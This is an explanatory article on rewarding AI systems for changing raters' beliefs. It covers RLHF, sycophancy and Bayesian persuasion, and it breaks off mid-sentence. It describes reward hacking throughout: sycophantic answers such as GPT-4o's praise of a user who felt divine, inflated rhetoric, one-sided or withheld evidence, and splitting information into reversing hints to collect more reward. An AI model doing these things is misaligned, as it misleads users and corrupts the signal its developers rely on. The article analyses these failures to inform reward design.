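# Using reported belief change as a reward signal for AI, and how it fails

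## What it means to reward an AI for changing someone's mind

Belief-change feedback scores an AI system's answers by their effect on what a reader believes. Readers either say whether an answer changed their mind or estimate, before and after reading it, how likely some claim is to be true. Developers then use the reported change as a reward, either by training the system to give answers that cause more of it or by picking the candidate answer that causes the most. This method varies the usual way of training chatbots, in which people reward the answers they like, and responds to a known weakness of that approach.

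### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method for turning one into an assistant, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on examples in question-and-answer form, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the sentence. Then they have models write several answers to each of many prompts and show the answers to raters, the people (or, increasingly, other AI models) whose judgements set the reward. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

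Nobody can afford to have people judge every answer that training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

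If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from the starting model. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model as a filter, generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that this process is now one part of a longer course of training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

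The reward model's score is a stand-in for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this stand-in the proxy reward, and describes reward hacking as a shift during training towards answers that raise the proxy while making the real objective worse. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. With further optimization, the model moves into kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's own training, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone determine the score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

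Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward does get better at what the developers measure, even on new prompts, but they were measuring the wrong thing from the start. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the reward then has the same blind spots as the judge.

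### Why approval is a flawed reward

The most important reward hack here is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user already thinks even when the facts or good judgement contradict it. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user told the model that they felt like both a god and a prophet, its reply treated this as a real and powerful discovery.

People like such answers, at least in milder forms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a personal dilemma where an online crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the crowd. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got the sycophantic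 version were more convinced that they were in the right, by roughly 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the replies higher in quality and trusted the model more. If their ratings had been used to train the model, they would have pushed it to side with users. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 commercial models already affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

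*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically how raters' liking for agreement gets into the model. Its idealised version of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers optimise, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a model originally agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point above every correcting one, the trained model agrees 54% of the time at β = 2 and, with the same reward model, 76% at β = 4. The effect nearly disappears if the original model already gives the same verdict almost every time, because there are then few differing answers to choose between.

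The raters' bias toward agreeable answers is smaller than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the answers in three collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the gap came from cases where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

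That is some comfort, though less than the averages imply. Shapira and colleagues' mechanism requires a gap only on prompts where the user is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a slightly negative one, −2.3 points, in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena records the votes of ordinary users who compare models on an open website, while Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries whom researchers recruited to study differences in values. So the flaw in approval depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, which is a reason to think that asking the same people a different question might produce a better reward.

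### The case for paying for belief change

People usually ask a question to learn something they don't know, so an answer that changes none of their beliefs seems to be worth little to them, even if they enjoyed reading it. A flatterer who repeats the rater's opinion in nicer words does well under an approval reward. The argument for a belief-change reward is that it gives the flatterer nothing, because the rater already held that opinion, and rewards only answers that contain a fact or an argument the rater had not taken into account. In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace applied a similar idea to hired informants, whom she would pay each time the buyer changes their mind.

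A flatterer can leave someone's opinion unchanged and still make them surer of it, so the argument's claim about flatterers is only half true. Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this with a guessing game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the hidden rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants wrote their best guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new set of numbers.

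Some participants had a chatbot with instructions to supply numbers that fitted their guess. If someone guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 8-10-12. Their ratings rose by 9.5 points on average between the first and last rounds, and 8.4% of them found the rule. With an ordinary chatbot that had no such instructions, ratings rose by 5.4 points and 5.9% found it. A further group got random sets of even numbers, chosen without regard to their guesses. Their ratings fell by 56.8 points, and 29.5% of them found the rule. (People could change their guess from round to round, so the rise or fall sometimes compares confidence in two different rules.)

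In Batista and Griffiths's explanation, a perfectly logical reader who mistakes hand-picked examples for a fair sample will grow more confident with each one, although the examples are no evidence that the guess is right. The effect doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking. A scheme that rewarded any increase in confidence would therefore reward this flattery. The experiments on personal conflicts show something similar. The preprint version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that a sycophantic reply to an imagined dilemma had an effect of 0.63 points on rated quality and 2.08 points on how right people felt. If the two scales are comparable, the flattery changed people's beliefs about themselves more than it changed their approval of the answer.

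So the case for rewarding belief change holds in a weaker form. An AI gains little by flattering a rater who has no opinion to reinforce, or one who is already so certain that their confidence can barely rise. But it can still earn a reward by flattering a rater who has an opinion and is less sure of it.

### What "belief change" can refer to

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence of 0.5, or 50%, means the person thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so researchers ask people for a number or a position on a scale and use the answer as a substitute. The 0–100 slider in the guessing game is a close substitute because its ends were labeled "Certainly Incorrect" and "Certainly Correct".

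Agreement scales are a looser measure of belief. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments on AI persuasion, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) describe one experiment in which people rated their agreement with conspiracy theories from 0 to 100, and another in which they gave their stance on social issues from 1 to 7. A 70 on an agreement scale might mean "70% likely" or "I'd go along with most of that". The step from 3 to 4 also may not be as big as the step from 6 to 7. Cheng and colleagues had this concern about their own data, so they repeated the analysis with a method that doesn't assume equal steps and reached the same conclusions. Opinions about policy pose a more basic problem, since a statement like "the city should ban cars" doesn't have a probability of being true. Noels and colleagues classify changes in such opinions as attitude change rather than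 belief change. A designer who wants to reward accuracy should make the same distinction and start with claims that have a right answer.

Even with a factual claim and a good scale, people use "belief change" for quite different records.

A reported change is the rater's own statement that an answer changed their mind. The forecasting website Metaculus has a "Changed my mind" button that readers can click under a comment, which its staff announced in August 2024 in the thread *christian's Quick takes* (2023). The announcement mentions comments so good that the reader reverses their forecast, comments that shift it by a few percentage points, and comments so clearly wrong that the reader moves the other way. A click alone doesn't distinguish these cases. On yes-or-no questions, readers can also revise their forecast on the spot, which adds some of the missing detail.

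A measured change is the difference between what a person states before reading an answer and what they state afterwards. It has a size and a direction, and the person doesn't have to notice or admit the change. But it also includes the effects of anything else that happened between the two statements. For example, people may think harder when asked a second time, or guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

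The last meaning of belief change is a difference between groups. Researchers randomly assign some people to read the answer and others, the control group, to read nothing, and compare the two. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article, against 43.5% of those who had read a version written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Because the assignment was random, the gap of about 19 points is good evidence of the article's effect. It can't show which readers the article persuaded, or whether it made a few of them less inclined to agree.

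Asking people whether an answer was persuasive produces none of these records. A reader can find an argument impressive and keep their opinion, so Noels and colleagues class such ratings as indirect evidence at best. The phrase has an unrelated use in AI training. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards a model for a rise in the probability it assigns to the known right answer, with no reader involved.

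### One rater, three records

Suppose a rater considers the claim that a town's bridge opened before 1900. She has no idea, so she sets a slider to 50%. She then reads an AI's answer, which argues that the style of the ironwork points to the 1890s. She moves the slider to 70% and clicks "I updated".

Her click is the reported change, and it would have been the same if she had moved to 51% or down to 20%. The measured change is +20 percentage points. The group difference requires more people. Suppose a hundred others read the same answer and end at 68% on average, while a hundred who read nothing end at 53%, perhaps because thinking about the question brings old-looking bridges to mind. The group difference is then 15 points, which is the answer's average effect. Nobody can tell how much of her own 20-point change would have happened without the answer.

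The extra people make this the most expensive record to use as a training reward. One control group can be used for every answer to the same question, but each answer still needs enough readers of its own to give a reliable average.

Now suppose that someone looks up the bridge in the town archive.

| Record | Archive gives 1894 (claim true) | Archive gives 1907 (claim false) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported change | "I updated" | "I updated" |
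| Measured change | +20 points | +20 points |
| Difference from control group | +15 points | +15 points |
| Movement of this rater relative to the truth | 20 points closer | 20 points further away |

A belief-change scheme collects the data in the top three rows, which are identical in both columns. Better sliders and bigger control groups would make those entries more precise, but the columns would still match. Filling in the last row requires checking the archive. For many of the questions people ask an AI, nobody has checked the archive yet, or there isn't one. Any developer who rewards belief change is therefore betting that the answers that change people's minds the most mostly move them towards the truth.

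## Choosing which change of belief to pay for

Whether that is a good bet depends partly on how the developer turns the two slider positions into a payment. Call the rater's credence before reading the answer p and her credence afterwards q, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a single message, a designer has four obvious formulas to choose from:

- Unsigned change is |q − p|, the size of the move in either direction.
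- Directional change is q − p if the developer told the AI to argue that the claim is true, and p − q if the developer told it to argue that the claim is false.
- Squared change is (q − p)², which also ignores direction but gives large moves extra weight.
- Accuracy gain is (p − y)² − (q − y)², the rater's squared error before reading minus her squared error afterwards.

The rater in the bridge example moved from 0.5 to 0.7. Her unsigned change is 0.2 and her squared change is 0.04. The directional change is +0.2 for an AI instructed to argue that the bridge opened before 1900, and −0.2 for one instructed to argue the opposite. Only the accuracy gain depends on the opening date in the archive. It is 0.25 − 0.09 = +0.16 if the date is 1894, and 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24 if it is 1907.

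### Scoring a credence against the truth

The squared error (q − y)² is called the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if stating her true belief gives a forecaster an expected score at least as good as any other statement would, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score.

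A line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Suppose a rater's real credence is r and she states x. Her expected penalty is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r)

Her report doesn't affect r(1 − r), which reflects her own uncertainty. The other term is zero only if she states x = r. If the penalty were the plain distance |x − y| instead, she would learn to exaggerate. With a credence of 0.7, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.

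A small adjustment can make a proper rule improper. A designer might prefer to reward the share of the original error that an answer removed, dividing the accuracy gain by (p − y)². Weather forecasters use similar ratios, called skill scores, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The distortion can be severe with a single claim. A rater who started at 0.2 and now believes 0.5 would get the best expected ratio by stating about 0.06, because if the claim is false, her starting error was small and even a modest increase is large in proportion to it.

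If the rater were paid for her gain in accuracy, she could increase her payment by deliberately giving a bad first answer. Paying her separately for the Brier score of each statement removes that incentive, and the AI's reward can still be the difference between the scores.

The logarithmic version of accuracy gain replaces squared errors with logarithms:

log q − log p if the claim is true, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false

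With natural logarithms, the bridge rater's move scores +0.34 if the claim is true and −0.51 if it is false. The Brier and logarithmic versions differ most over confident mistakes. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 on a false claim scores −0.73 under the Brier version and −3.9 under the logarithmic one. Going to 1 scores negative infinity under the logarithmic version, so a developer who trains on it has to cap the credences. The sign of any borrowed formula is also worth checking. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties, and a developer who mixed up the two would be training the AI to mislead.

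Both versions need y. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) makes the same distinction, using proper scoring rules to price information where the truth is available and relying on human buyers or evaluators elsewhere. The other three formulas are attractive because they don't need y. Under one strong assumption about the rater, squared change is a perfect substitute for accuracy gain.

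### The best case: a Bayesian rater

This assumes the rater is Bayesian, meaning that she updates exactly as much as the evidence warrants and accounts for how the speaker chose that evidence. Suppose 60% of bridges from before 1900 have a certain kind of ironwork, against 40% of later ones, and an AI always reports whether the town's bridge has it. A Bayesian rater who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge was built before 1900 moves to 0.6 if the AI reports the ironwork and to 0.4 if it reports none. She initially considers the two reports equally likely, so her average credence afterwards is still 0.5.

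This holds for any evidence. Write m for a message the AI might send. After reading m, a Bayesian rater's credence q is the probability that the claim is true given m. Averaging over all the messages she might have received gives

E[q] = Σ P(m) × P(y = 1 given m) = P(y = 1) = p

If she expects the answer to leave her at 0.6 on average, she should already be at 0.6. So the expected value of q − p is zero, and so is the expected directional reward, whichever side the developer assigns. The AI can still earn a positive reward on a particular question, but its gains and losses cancel out on average.

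Squared change behaves differently. Suppose a message has left the rater at q, and she is right to be there, so the claim is true with probability q. By the algebra for the Brier score, her expected penalty at her new credence is q(1 − q). If she had kept her old credence it would have been (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other gives

expected accuracy gain = (q − p)²

In the ironwork example, a rater who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.09 if the claim is true and loses 0.11 if it is false. Since the claim is true 60% of the time, her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01, which is the square of 0.1. The developer can therefore reward squared change without opening the archive and, on average, reward accuracy. The proof assumes only that q is right, so it holds even if the rater's starting p was foolish.

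Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove a general version. They call a measure of belief change valid if there is some decision for which it equals the value of the news to the decision-maker. The valid measure for the Brier score is squared change. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is 0.02 for the move from 0.5 to 0.6. This is again the rater's expected gain in score.

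Unsigned change has no such justification. Frankel and Kamenica show that there is no decision for which the value of news always equals the absolute difference between the credences before and after it. Suppose the rater will act on a claim if her credence is above 0.5. News that takes her from 0.49 to 0.9 is valuable because it changes what she does, but news that takes her from 0.51 to 0.9 has no value because she would have acted anyway. Now suppose the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A change twice as large is twice as likely to cross the cutoff, and the average value when it does is also twice as large, so the value of the news grows with the square of the change.

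The plain distance between a person's current belief and their last one does measure surprise, as Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) define it in *Suspense and surprise*. They use it to study how mystery novels and game shows should reveal information to entertain their audience. A developer who rewards unsigned change is therefore rewarding surprise. This has some merit, because only real information can surprise a Bayesian audience, but it rewards changes in the wrong proportions. Ten moves of 0.1 receive the same total reward as two moves of 0.5, although they contribute only a fifth as much expected accuracy.

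### What a rational rater still lets through

Economists have studied the Bayesian rater mostly from the speaker's side. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a speaker with an agenda can gain from an audience that fully understands the agenda. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full result.

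An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get 60 with one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 are innocent, but she convicts them all because an even chance of guilt is enough for her to convict. She acquits the remaining 40, who are all innocent.

The judge's credence in guilt goes up by 0.2 in 60 cases and down by 0.3 in 40, so the average change is zero, as it must be if the judge is rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a speaker can produce any spread of final beliefs in a rational listener, as long as they average out to the starting belief. A prosecutor would therefore earn nothing on average from this investigation under a directional reward, but would double their income under a fee per conviction.

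For the design of a reward, this means that recording a decision instead of a credence opens a loophole even with ideal raters. A developer who pays whenever a rater ends above 50%, or switches her vote, is paying by the conviction. The same applies to coarse opinion scales. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, frame their work as Bayesian persuasion and reward a model for moving a simulated rater up a seven-point scale of support for a claim. An average rise on that scale doesn't by itself prove that the rater was irrational, because each point is a choice with its own cutoff. (They acknowledge that their simulated raters are not perfectly Bayesian.)

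The shape of the reward also matters. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, a speaker does best by revealing everything if the reward curves upward as the listener's belief changes, and by revealing nothing if it curves downward. Squared change curves upward, so full disclosure would earn an average of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for the prosecutor's selective investigation. Suppose instead that a designer rewards directional change but, worried about manipulation, gives less reward per point for large rises while still penalizing falls in full. That reward curves downward, so an AI facing a Bayesian rater would do best to send her an uninformative answer.

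Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker can't distort or conceal a result after obtaining it. A language model can do both, and it can also spread its evidence over several turns, which raises further problems. A Bayesian rater would take account of the omissions. Squared change can therefore replace accuracy gain only if raters are good at noticing what an answer leaves out.

### When rhetoric moves the rater too far

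Suppose the AI reports the same ironwork in a more stirring way, describing the rivets, mentioning the experts who would agree and sounding sure of itself. None of this adds evidence, so the rater should still move from 0.5 to 0.6, but she moves to 0.8.

Her squared change is 0.09 instead of 0.01, so the AI's reward is nine times as large. Her accuracy gain is 0.21 if the claim is true and −0.39 if it is false. The probability that the claim is true is still only 0.6, so her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.21 − 0.4 × 0.39 = −0.03. On average, this report leaves her less accurate than if she had read nothing, whereas the plain report would have improved her accuracy. With logarithms instead of squares, the AI's reward still rises, from 0.02 to 0.19, while the rater's expected gain falls from 0.02 to −0.08.

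If r is the credence that the evidence warrants, then for any p and q

expected accuracy gain = (p − r)² − (q − r)²

A rater therefore benefits from an answer if it leaves her closer to r than she was before. If she moves in the right direction, she can go up to twice as far as she should and still come out ahead. The reward for squared change has no such turning point:

| Rater moves from 0.5 to | Squared change | Expected accuracy gain when the evidence warrants 0.6 |
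|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.03 |

When raters are cautious, as in the top row, the scheme rewards a sound answer too little, which is wasteful but does little harm. The bottom of the table is the problem, because an AI in training will look for answers that move raters further down it.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A scheme that rewards an AI for how far it changes people's beliefs will therefore reward weak points too much and strong points too little, relative to what the evidence is worth, even before the AI learns any rhetoric.

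*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to measure overreaction without an answer key. It measures a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in credence equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind a lot without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

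They applied this test to over three thousand forecasters who had given probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Those whose beliefs moved too much on one event also tended to overreact on others, so a developer might be able to identify the raters who overreact most and leave them out. An excess of 20% is modest compared with the ironwork example, where the reward was nine times too large. But the forecasters were reacting to news that nobody had optimised for its effect on their forecasts.

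The test can't detect unjustified belief change when a rater starts at 50%. If p is her starting belief and q her final one, the difference between squared change and the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q), which is zero whenever p is 0.5. The rater whom rhetoric moved from 0.5 to 0.8 has a squared change of 0.09, and her uncertainty also fell by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, so she passes. Claims on which raters start at 50% are a natural choice for a belief-change scheme because they leave the most room to move, but the test is useless on them. A developer who wants to use it should include plenty of claims on which raters already lean one way.

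### Answers that rightly change nothing

Some good answers don't change the rater's belief. Suppose she is 90% sure that a medicine is safe with alcohol, asks an AI to check, and gets a careful reply that supports about that level of confidence. The reply earns zero under all four formulas. Frankel and Kamenica intend this result, since one of their conditions for a valid measure is that news that doesn't affect beliefs contains no information. If the reply instead moves her to 95%, the squared change is 0.0025, a quarter of what the plain ironwork report earned.

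Giving the careful reply zero reward does the most harm when the AI can choose between answers. Suppose the medicine is in fact safe, and another reply dwells on rare side effects and lowers the rater's belief that it is safe from 90% to 60%. This alarming reply earns 0.3 under unsigned change and 0.09 under squared change, so both formulas favor it over the careful reply. Under accuracy gain it earns 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15, so the careful reply is the better choice even though it still earns zero.

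When several answers go to raters with the same starting credence, the starting error, (p − y)², is the same for every answer and doesn't affect how they rank. The developer could then drop it and reward only final accuracy, −(q − y)². Subtracting the starting error helps when raters start with different credences, because an answer then gets no credit for having gone to someone who was already well informed.

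A formula based only on p and q can't reward better grounds for the same credence, because the rater's slider doesn't move. If her 90% used to rest on a hunch and now rests on a clinical guideline, she is better equipped to answer the next person who tries to talk her out of it.

### Moving people towards a coin flip

The zero average for directional change also gives a way to test the raters. A researcher flips a coin to decide which side of each claim the AI will argue for, and tells the raters so. The coin has no information about the truth. A Bayesian rater who can see which side the AI is on should then have the same average credence after reading as before, whether the AI argued for the claim or against it. A steady average shift towards the assigned side would mean that raters give one-sided arguments more weight than they deserve. (Experiments on selecting and training persuasive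 answers do find shifts towards assigned sides.)

The raters must be able to tell which side the AI was assigned. If they can't, even a perfect Bayesian would move somewhat towards that side, because she wouldn't know which way to correct for the selection. This is rarely a problem with openly argumentative text.

The coin flip is also essential, because E[q] = p describes only what the rater herself expects. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A developer who knows that a common belief is false should therefore expect good answers to move the raters who hold it towards the truth. Predictable movement is a sign of a problem when it follows the result of a coin flip, but not when it is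 towards the truth.

If raters move by an average of d towards whichever side the coin picked, their expected squared error is at least d² higher than that of an ideal reader of the same arguments. An average shift of 0.1 adds at least 0.01, enough to cancel the whole benefit of the plain ironwork report. Arguments with more evidence in them can still leave raters better informed overall, so the shift doesn't prove that reading them did harm, but it does show that some of a directional reward depends on which side the developer happened to assign.

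Accuracy gain avoids this problem but has two others. If the AI can already identify a claim as true, it gets the most reward by making the rater certain of it, by any means available. The move to 0.8 on weak ironwork evidence is therefore rewarded with 0.21 whenever the bridge is old. Accuracy gain also relies on an answer key, which may contain mistakes.

| Reward | What the developer needs | What it pays for by mistake |
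|---|---|---|
| Unsigned change | Credences before and after | Surprise, needless alarm, and overreaction in either direction |
| Directional change | Credences before and after, and an assigned side | One-sided arguments that raters don't discount enough |
| Squared change | Credences before and after, from raters who update as far as the evidence warrants | Rhetoric, with the highest pay for the biggest overreactions |
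| Accuracy gain, Brier version | Credences before and after, and the right answer | Bad arguments for true claims, and agreement with errors in the answer key |
| Accuracy gain, logarithmic version | The same, with a cap on extreme credences | The same, with larger losses for contradicting a wrong answer key confidently |

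## Paying for belief change over a whole conversation

Unsigned change, directional change, squared change and accuracy gain each score a single answer, but a chatbot usually replies several times. If a developer records the rater's credence after every reply, the obvious way to reward the AI is to apply a formula to each step and add up the results. This is harmless for some formulas, but others give the AI a reason to push the rater's credence up and down repeatedly.

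### Hiring an informant you don't trust

The case for paying repeatedly comes from Katja Grace's *how to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from a knowledgeable informant they don't trust. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is genuine but can't see what the informant leaves out, so an informant with plenty of evidence can make a case for either answer. The buyer also can't pay extra for the true answer, because they don't know which answer is true. Grace proposes that the buyer pay the informant a fee each time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period.

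An informant who wants the money won't stop while the buyer still holds a conclusion that the full evidence contradicts, because handing over the rest would change the buyer's mind again and earn another fee. The buyer therefore ends up with the conclusion that the full evidence supports, even if they never see all of it.

Nobody needs an answer key for this. Grace thinks it even works for questions about what someone ought to do, and that the informant needn't share or understand the buyer's values. The buyer could cheat by privately changing their mind and refusing to admit it. Grace's remedy is to tie the stated belief to an action or a bet that takes effect if the period ends without further evidence. (Raters in AI training don't pay the reward out of their own pockets, so they have less reason to cheat in this way.)

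The argument depends on the evidence being genuine. A language model can invent a source, and a rater who can't check it may change her mind without any real evidence. The argument also depends on how the buyer responds to the full evidence. If seeing all of it would leave her with the wrong answer, the informant's best strategy will also leave her with the wrong answer.

### Christiano's objection

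Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, eventually rejected Grace's proposal. Evan Hubinger (2020) reports in *AI safety via market making* that Christiano concluded an informant who plans ahead will split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect more money.

Suppose the informant has seven equally strong clues about when the bridge opened, four pointing to a date before 1900 and three to a later one, and the buyer leans very slightly towards the later date. She changes her mind once if she gets all seven clues together, but seven times if the informant alternates them, starting with a clue for the early date. She ends up favoring the early date either way, so Grace's guarantee still holds, but the buyer pays seven times as much when the clues alternate.

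With credences and unsigned change, the price has no upper limit. Take a Bayesian rater who starts at 0.5. If the AI reveals the truth at once, she moves to 0 or 1 and the AI earns 0.5. Suppose it instead gives her a series of hints, each of which moves her up or down by 0.05. Her expected credence after a hint has to equal her credence before it, so from her point of view the two directions are equally likely. (The hints still carry information. If the claim is true, the first one points upwards 55% of the time, and if it is false, 45% of the time.) Her credence then takes a random walk until it reaches 0 or 1. For a starting credence p and steps of size d,

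expected number of hints = p(1 − p) / d²

expected total unsigned change = p(1 − p) / d

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the walk takes 100 hints on average and earns 5, ten times as much as telling her straight away. With d = 0.01, it takes 2,500 hints on average and earns 25.

Splitting a belief change into small steps doesn't raise the reward, since ten steps of 0.05 straight from 0.5 to 1 also add up to 0.5. The extra reward comes entirely from reversals. When the claim is true, an average walk has 55 steps up and 45 down, so nearly half the AI's hints move the rater away from the truth. A Bayesian rater who kept going would eventually reach the truth, but a real rater would probably stop long before the hundredth message, with whatever credence she had at that point.

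One response is to reduce the AI's reward according to how much of the rater's time it uses. Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) makes an earlier proposal of this kind for settling arguments. Two people who disagree get a budget of "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of the judge's time. They stake these points on what the judge will believe, and anyone who runs out can make no more claims. A similar penalty on each of an AI's messages would make splitting less rewarding, but a small one isn't enough. If the penalty is 0.05 per message, the walk in steps of 0.05 earns nothing on average, but the AI would just use bigger pieces. Steps of 0.1 need only 25 messages and still earn 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, compared with 0.45 for revealing everything at once.

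### Totals that splitting can't raise

Rewarding squared change works much better. A step of 0.05 earns the AI 0.0025, so 100 such steps earn 0.25, the same as moving the rater from 0.5 to certainty in one message.

The reason is the equality behind Augenblick and Rabin's test: a Bayesian's expected squared change equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, p(1 − p). This follows because q averages p:

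E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

When the developer adds up the steps, the uncertainty left after one message cancels against the uncertainty before the next. Only the first and last terms remain:

expected total = uncertainty at the start − expected uncertainty at the end

The total reduction in uncertainty depends only on the rater's starting and final beliefs. A rater who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain has lost 0.25 of uncertainty, whether that took one message or a thousand.

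Frankel and Kamenica make this a general requirement, counting a measure of belief change as valid only if the expected total from two pieces of evidence is the same in either order. Suppose an AI can report the bridge's ironwork, which moves a rater's belief from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, and the opening date from the archive, which settles the question. Under squared change, the total is 0.25 if the archive comes first, because the ironwork then adds nothing, and an expected 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 if the ironwork comes first. Under unsigned change, the expected total is 0.5 with the archive first but 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.58 with the ironwork first, so an AI rewarded for unsigned change will learn to save the decisive fact for last.

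The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the counterpart of squared change for logarithmic scores, passes the same test. Its running total equals the fall in entropy, about 0.69 for a rater who goes from 0.5 to certainty.

All this holds only for a Bayesian rater. Suppose rhetoric moves a rater from 0.5 to 0.8, and opposing rhetoric then moves her back to 0.5. She has learned nothing, but the AI has earned a reward of 0.09 twice, and it can repeat the process. This kind of overreaction is easy to detect. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't detect it from a single message to a rater who starts at 0.5, but it can from the round trip, because the squared changes add up to 0.18 while her uncertainty hasn't fallen.

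| Reward, added up over all messages | 0.5 to certainty at once | 0.5 to certainty in steps of 0.05 | 0.5 to 0.8 and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned change | 0.5 | 5 on average | 0.6 |
| Directional change | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |
| Squared change | 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0.18 |
| Accuracy gain, Brier version | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Directional change and accuracy gain depend only on the first and last credences, for any rater and in every conversation, because the intermediate values cancel. A developer without an answer key can get the same protection by giving a single reward for the squared difference between the first and last credences. This stops both splitting and round trips, but it also removes the feature that made Grace's scheme attractive.

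### The correction that goes missing

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show what goes wrong when a seller of information earns only the value the buyer sees in it right after reading. Their buyer must state the probability of an event and will receive a logarithmic score. She starts at 0.1. The seller knows two facts, a persuasive claim that would raise her credence to 0.4 and context that weakens the claim. A buyer who knows both should be at 0.2.

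The paper gives the seller's reward as log 0.4 − log 0.1 for the claim alone and log 0.2 − log 0.1 for both facts, or about 1.39 and 0.69 with natural logarithms. Those are the buyer's gains if the event happens. The paper's own definition of value (its equation 2) also covers the case where it doesn't, weighting the two cases by her new credence:

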